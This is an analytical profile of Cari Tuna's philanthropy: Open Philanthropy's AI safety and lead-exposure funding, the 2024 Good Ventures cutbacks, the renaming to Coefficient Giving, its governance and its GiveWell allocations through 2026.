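Tuna described three uses for the AI money: testing what the most advanced systems can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or dangerous biological research; working on technical and policy safeguards; and training people for careers in AI safety and governance. This leaves out much of what worries the public about AI. She told the Associated Press in 2025 that bias and job disruption deserve attention, but the organisation's "comparative advantage" was in helping to make more powerful AI safe and useful.

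Comparative advantage is a reasonable basis for dividing up work. After ten years in one field, Open Philanthropy had contacts and expertise there that it would have had to build from nothing in labour policy. But the argument is partly circular, because that advantage comes from its choice of those risks in 2015. Her point about commercial incentives doesn't settle the matter either, because companies also have little reason to pay for the jobs their products displace. The better argument for her position is the size of the worst risks, such as an autonomous system designing a new pathogen, but that argument depends on how likely one thinks they are.

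### Lead poisoning

Lead exposure irreversibly damages children's brains and bodies. Open Philanthropy first identified it as a possible cause to fund in 2019, but then moved slowly. Tuna told Stanford PACS that there were several reasons, including a decision to wait for more data and research. She said that the delay stays with her and that "those are years we can't get back". The work has since grown a great deal, partly through the multi-donor Lead Exposure Action Fund.

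Oddly, Open Philanthropy funded work on AI risk well before work on lead exposure. In 2015 most people thought the risks of AI were speculative, and Tuna herself did not feel their urgency. Lead was already harming children, and it belonged to global health, the area she cared about most. One likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy held the two causes to different standards of evidence. Nobody could expect good data on a future catastrophe, so the AI team went ahead without it. In global health, better data was obtainable, and waiting for it felt responsible.

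Waiting is worthwhile if the new information is likely to change a funder's decisions enough to outweigh the harm in the meantime. Tuna did not say what the extra research taught them, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was a mistake and how much was necessary to spend the money well. She also did not say who decided to wait. She concludes that uncertainty "doesn't have to mean inaction". She had tried to make the same correction a decade earlier, when she described herself as sometimes too averse to risk.

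### The 2024 withdrawal from some causes

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few "sub-causes" (areas within its larger causes) and by default would not enter new causes in the near term. These areas made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one cause. The foundation said that rapid expansion had stretched its leaders too thin, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to. It apologised to grantees and acknowledged that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

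Good Ventures took responsibility for the decision and said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it. The statement doesn't name Tuna or separate her views from her husband's. She headed the foundation, and Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, introduced it to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum as "Cari and Dustin's philanthropy", so she shared responsibility for the decision. Moskovitz gave the detailed public defence, answering critics in the comments on that post. He wrote mainly about himself, so his reasons can't be assumed to be hers. He said he had deferred to others "for a really long time, until it became too much", and gave the example of insect welfare, which he had thought about for years without being convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows and pigs.

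Rethink Priorities, a research group, was among those affected. In a later forum discussion, *Has your organisation lost funding*, one of its staff wrote that Good Ventures had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months, including research on shrimp and farmed insects. Another funder had agreed to keep the insect work going through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The staff member was less sure, but thought the group had also lost significant money for research on whether digital systems could be sentient.

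Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, had a different complaint. He had spent years on projects meant to bring in other funders, and Open Philanthropy had declined to fund them and, he felt, discouraged him from continuing. Now the field was suffering from its dependence on one foundation. Moskovitz replied that he also wanted more donors, regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility.

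For the reasons given in these objections, the 5% figure understates the effect. A sum that is small for Good Ventures can be most of the money in a tiny field, and Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. The episode is also hard to square with Tuna's account of how she worked. She told Stanford PACS that she had changed her mind most about the importance of letting the people with the deepest understanding set direction, even into areas that felt less intuitive to her. In 2024, her foundation overruled some of those people when it declined to fund work that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to do on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration.

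In October 2025, Berger wrote that Good Ventures was again open to supporting work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants case by case.

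## Board chair and the change to Coefficient Giving, 2025–2026

By then Tuna had gone from president to chair of both Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Neither organisation appears to have announced the change, but descriptions of her published elsewhere narrow down the date. Time still called her president of Open Philanthropy on 5 September 2024. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on her listed her as president of both organisations in mid-April 2025, and as chair of both after an edit on 30 April. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy Innovation Summit 2025* (2025) lists her as president of Good Ventures but chair of Open Philanthropy, so her title at Open Philanthropy probably changed first.

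Tuna may have given up the title of president in late 2024. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that the rest of his leadership team had been in their roles for less than six months when 2025 began. The team includes Emily Oehlsen, the current president, and VoxDev's *Emily Oehlsen* shows that she had the title before the renaming. The late 2024 date assumes that she got the title when she started her new role. The change at Good Ventures probably followed in early 2025, though conference programmes often list old titles.

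The Time article was part of the magazine's 2024 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. It noted criticism that Open Philanthropy funded work on extreme dangers while neglecting present harms such as bias. Tuna replied by email, "Today's AI biases foreshadow tomorrow's critical risks." In May 2025 Peter Carbonara profiled the couple for Time's philanthropy list, and the magazine corrected its quotation of her the next day. Coefficient Giving also mentions that Forbes has recognized her, and she spoke about mentorship at the 2025 Forbes Impact Summit.

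### What the chair does

The name Coefficient Giving covers several legal entities, according to the organisation's *Our Structure*. Most staff work for two of them, neither of which makes grants. Coefficient Giving LLC, a limited liability company, employs the people who investigate and recommend grants. Coefficient Giving Research, a nonprofit, employs most of the people who study possible causes to fund and evaluate results. The grants come from the Good Ventures Foundation, from donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants), from a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors and from the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a social welfare organisation.

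Tuna chairs the boards of the company and the research nonprofit, and Moskovitz and Berger sit on both. The fourth seat belongs to Hassenfeld at the company and to Rakesh Mehta at the nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* describes almost the same arrangement before the renaming and adds that Tuna and Moskovitz covered the operating costs.

Neither page lists the chair's duties, but two decisions in late 2025 suggest how she and Berger divide the work. Berger decided to change the name. The board approved a plan to set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. GiveWell says the board voted on 8 December. Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the global health work, published the reasoning. The board therefore votes on at least some very large commitments, and Berger runs the organisation. His letter covers matters such as hiring about 70 people, making pay more competitive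 and shortening the approval process for low-risk grants. Tuna once signed off individual grants as president, which is not normally a chair's job.

She still has a great deal of influence. She and Moskovitz hold half the seats on each board and supply most of the money, and as chair of Good Ventures she has a say in how fast to spend it. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote that Good Ventures had long wanted to spend faster, and that Coefficient Giving was now deferring more to that preference.

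### The new name

According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the leadership team debated in February 2025 whether to rename the organisation or just rebuild its website. It decided to look for a new name but keep the old one if nothing better turned up. A naming agency then proposed Coefficient Giving. In algebra, a coefficient multiplies the term next to it, as the organisation hopes to multiply the effect of its donors' money. The word also contains "co", for collaboration, and "efficient", for cost-effectiveness.

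Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving mainly because outsiders thought it and Good Ventures were the same thing. That had been nearly true while the staff worked mostly with one couple's money, but the confusion was unhelpful once they wanted to attract other donors. People also confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations. The word "open" also fitted less well than before, because the organisation had found its early level of transparency hard to keep up as it grew.

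In the biggest practical change, programmes became funds that other donors can join. Each fund has its own featured grants and its own page, which names the contributors who agree to be listed. The programmes had previously shared one central grants database, so it is now harder for anyone checking the organisation's work to look across all the grants at once. The mission, the three tests for choosing causes and the partnership with Good Ventures stayed the same.

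Berger argued for expansion in the essay *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025), writing that three-quarters of the wealthiest American billionaires had given away less than 5% of their wealth. In the organisation's conversations with donors, one of the most common reasons for not giving more was doubt that they could find outstanding opportunities. But those donors had already chosen to talk to a philanthropic adviser. Billionaires who don't want to give are unlikely to be among them, and better advice won't do much to change their minds.

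### How a multi-donor fund works

The Lead Exposure Action Fund, Open Philanthropy's first multidonor fund, launched in September 2024 after the slow start that Tuna regrets. According to Coefficient Giving's *Multidonor funds*, researchers began by looking at how much harm lead does and how much philanthropists were spending on it, which was only about $15 million a year. They commissioned new studies where the evidence was thin, as on schooling, then made small grants through GiveWell to find out whether anything worked. One grant funded testing and reducing lead in South Asian spices, and another supported a group that helped Malawi's government launch a ban on lead paint, which cut that paint's market share by 60%. In 2023 the staff began a four-year plan, and over the following year they recruited 12 philanthropic partners to fund it. According to Berger's essay, a donor who had independently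 decided to work on lead suggested pooling the money.

Donors pay into the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which is housed at the public charity Coefficient Giving Advisors, and Coefficient Giving's staff manage the grantmaking. Open Philanthropy's *LEAF — Lead Exposure Reduction* records $20 million from Good Ventures over four years and, at that point, more than $80 million from other partners. The total later passed $125 million. Coefficient Giving's *Lead Exposure Action Fund* reports more than 20 grants so far, worth over $60 million.

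Coacci reports that the backers include the Gates Foundation. Anna McKelvey, whose husband co-founded the payment company Square, told the Associated Press that joint funds save the couple from competing for talent and duplicating work. In return, contributors give up some control over individual grants. Donors who want to keep that control can choose from a list of possible grants that Coefficient Giving draws up.

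The Abundance and Growth Fund, which launched in March 2025 with $120 million, relies more heavily on Tuna and Moskovitz. Good Ventures committed $60 million and other private funders matched it, according to Open Philanthropy. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, also contributed. The fund supports research and advocacy to remove barriers to building homes and energy infrastructure and to speed up scientific progress. It expanded work Open Philanthropy already supported, including early grants to campaigners for more housing.

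It will be harder to tell whether this fund has worked. Researchers can test children's blood for lead before and after a government acts, but a housing law usually has many supporters, so it is hard to say how much one funder's money contributed.

### Other donors' money and the couple's own

Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through the organisation in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. Ten years earlier, Krieger and Trigger had committed less than $1 million. According to Berger's letter, the organisation's 2025 total from all donors was more than $1 billion, so outside donors supplied roughly a fifth.

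The couple's own giving since 2011 totalled more than $4 billion in November 2025 and more than $5 billion in Tuna's 2026 interview with Stanford PACS. Both figures are rounded minimums, so the couple may not have given a full $1 billion in the months between. Coefficient Giving had also directed more than $4 billion, counting from 2014, according to its 2025 press release on the renaming, so the couple's total is easy to confuse with the organisation's.

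In *Our Story*, a letter on the Good Ventures website, Moskovitz and Tuna write that they will continue until they have "moved the last dollar out the door". Berger's essay describes their commitment more precisely as spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes.

### Why the advice is free

Coefficient Giving does not charge donors for advice and has no firm minimum, though Berger's essay invited people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. By then, ten people worked on partnerships with donors.

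Tuna's case for helping other donors draws on her own start in philanthropy. She told Stanford PACS that there had been no infrastructure for people with a lot of money and no fixed ideas about where to give it, and that she had valued other donors' mentorship. Many donors now tell her they want to give but are reluctant to build a foundation and a strategy from scratch. She wants to spare them the years she spent on it, and she finds it more fun to give with other people. She told an Associated Press interviewer for The Chronicle of Philanthropy that most of Coefficient Giving's funding partners are not part of the effective altruism community.

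It makes sense to share research that the couple has already paid for. But the $200 million from other donors overstates what the advice achieved, because some of those donors would have given the money away anyway, perhaps to something nearly as good. Habryka complained in 2024 that his field depended on one foundation, and the outside money has probably done little to change that, because it has gone mostly to global health.

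Asked about the next five to ten years, Tuna said she hoped that malaria and tuberculosis would be on the verge of elimination worldwide, that the couple's giving would have helped the world handle advanced AI better, and that many more donors would be working together. The AI goal is harder to check than progress against malaria because it requires estimating what would have happened without the couple's giving. The interviewer didn't press her on how she would judge it. Stanford PACS is a friendly venue for Tuna, who used to sit on its advisory board.

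### Her seats on two linked boards

The board of Coefficient Giving's company probably approved the $175 million. Two of the board's four members, Tuna and Hassenfeld, also had roles at GiveWell, which would recommend how to spend the money.

Both organisations disclose these links, but they say less about how they handle them. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013, last updated May 2025) says that another director, Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, stays out of decisions about two charities whose chief executives help select Anthropic's board. It mentions no similar arrangement for Tuna. GiveWell's board does review its directors' conflict-of-interest statements every year, according to its *Insurance Review and Sundry Items* (2020).

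Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to declare close relationships, and its lawyers can recommend that they step aside. The policy generally discourages "team members" from joining the boards of grantees, but the public summary doesn't specify whether that includes the chair. In 2017 GiveWell kept Tuna out of the vote on selling Open Philanthropy's assets. Neither organisation said in its announcement of the $175 million whether she or Hassenfeld abstained.

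Close ties to GiveWell could affect how Coefficient Giving compares GiveWell's grants with its own, though Tuna doesn't stand to make money from GiveWell. Coefficient Giving tries to divide its global health money so that the last dollar does as much good through GiveWell as through its own grants. The two organisations score grants in different units, so the division depends on how Coefficient Giving converts between them.

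Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains how it revised the conversion. Each organisation's researchers scored a sample of the other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's, but Coefficient Giving rated its own about three times as highly as GiveWell did. It gave both views equal weight and raised its correction for such differences from 1.18 to 1.6. It also values health 25% more than GiveWell does, relative to income, and had raised its estimate of health's share of the benefits of GiveWell's grants from 50% to 77%. The combined effect is

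$$\frac{1.6}{1.18}\times\frac{1+0.25\times 0.77}{1+0.25\times 0.50}\approx 1.44$$

so GiveWell's recommendations looked 44% better than before. The revision favoured an organisation that Tuna helps govern, but this is weak evidence of favouritism. Most of the increase came from GiveWell's doubts about riskier grants, and Coefficient Giving published its reasoning. Berger and Reid also thought they were probably mildly biased the other way, towards their own organisation's work.

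### The $1 billion for 2026

On 23 July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that it expected much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and others. It wanted to fund the best opportunities while they were available and help charities grow enough to use the later money. It also thought that advanced AI might make the world so much richer that giving would matter less. To spend more, it halved its standard for health grants. A grant now had to save a year of healthy life for every $100, instead of the roughly $50 implied by the old standard.

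The $1 billion commitment makes GiveWell more dependent on one funder. It is more than twice the $415 million that GiveWell raised from all its donors in 2024. Coefficient Giving calls it "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state" and warns that the future money depends on volatile assets and may never arrive. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that its research team has grown from 38 people to 79 in two years and is still hiring. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and is a director of GiveWell, so if the funding falls sharply, she will be on the boards of both the organisation making the cut and the one absorbing it.

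Some of the $1 billion went towards Coefficient Giving's largest grant, announced on 24 August (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together gave the Against Malaria Foundation $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, including $212 million from Good Ventures. The grant will buy about 90 million nets, which GiveWell estimates will prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death prevented.
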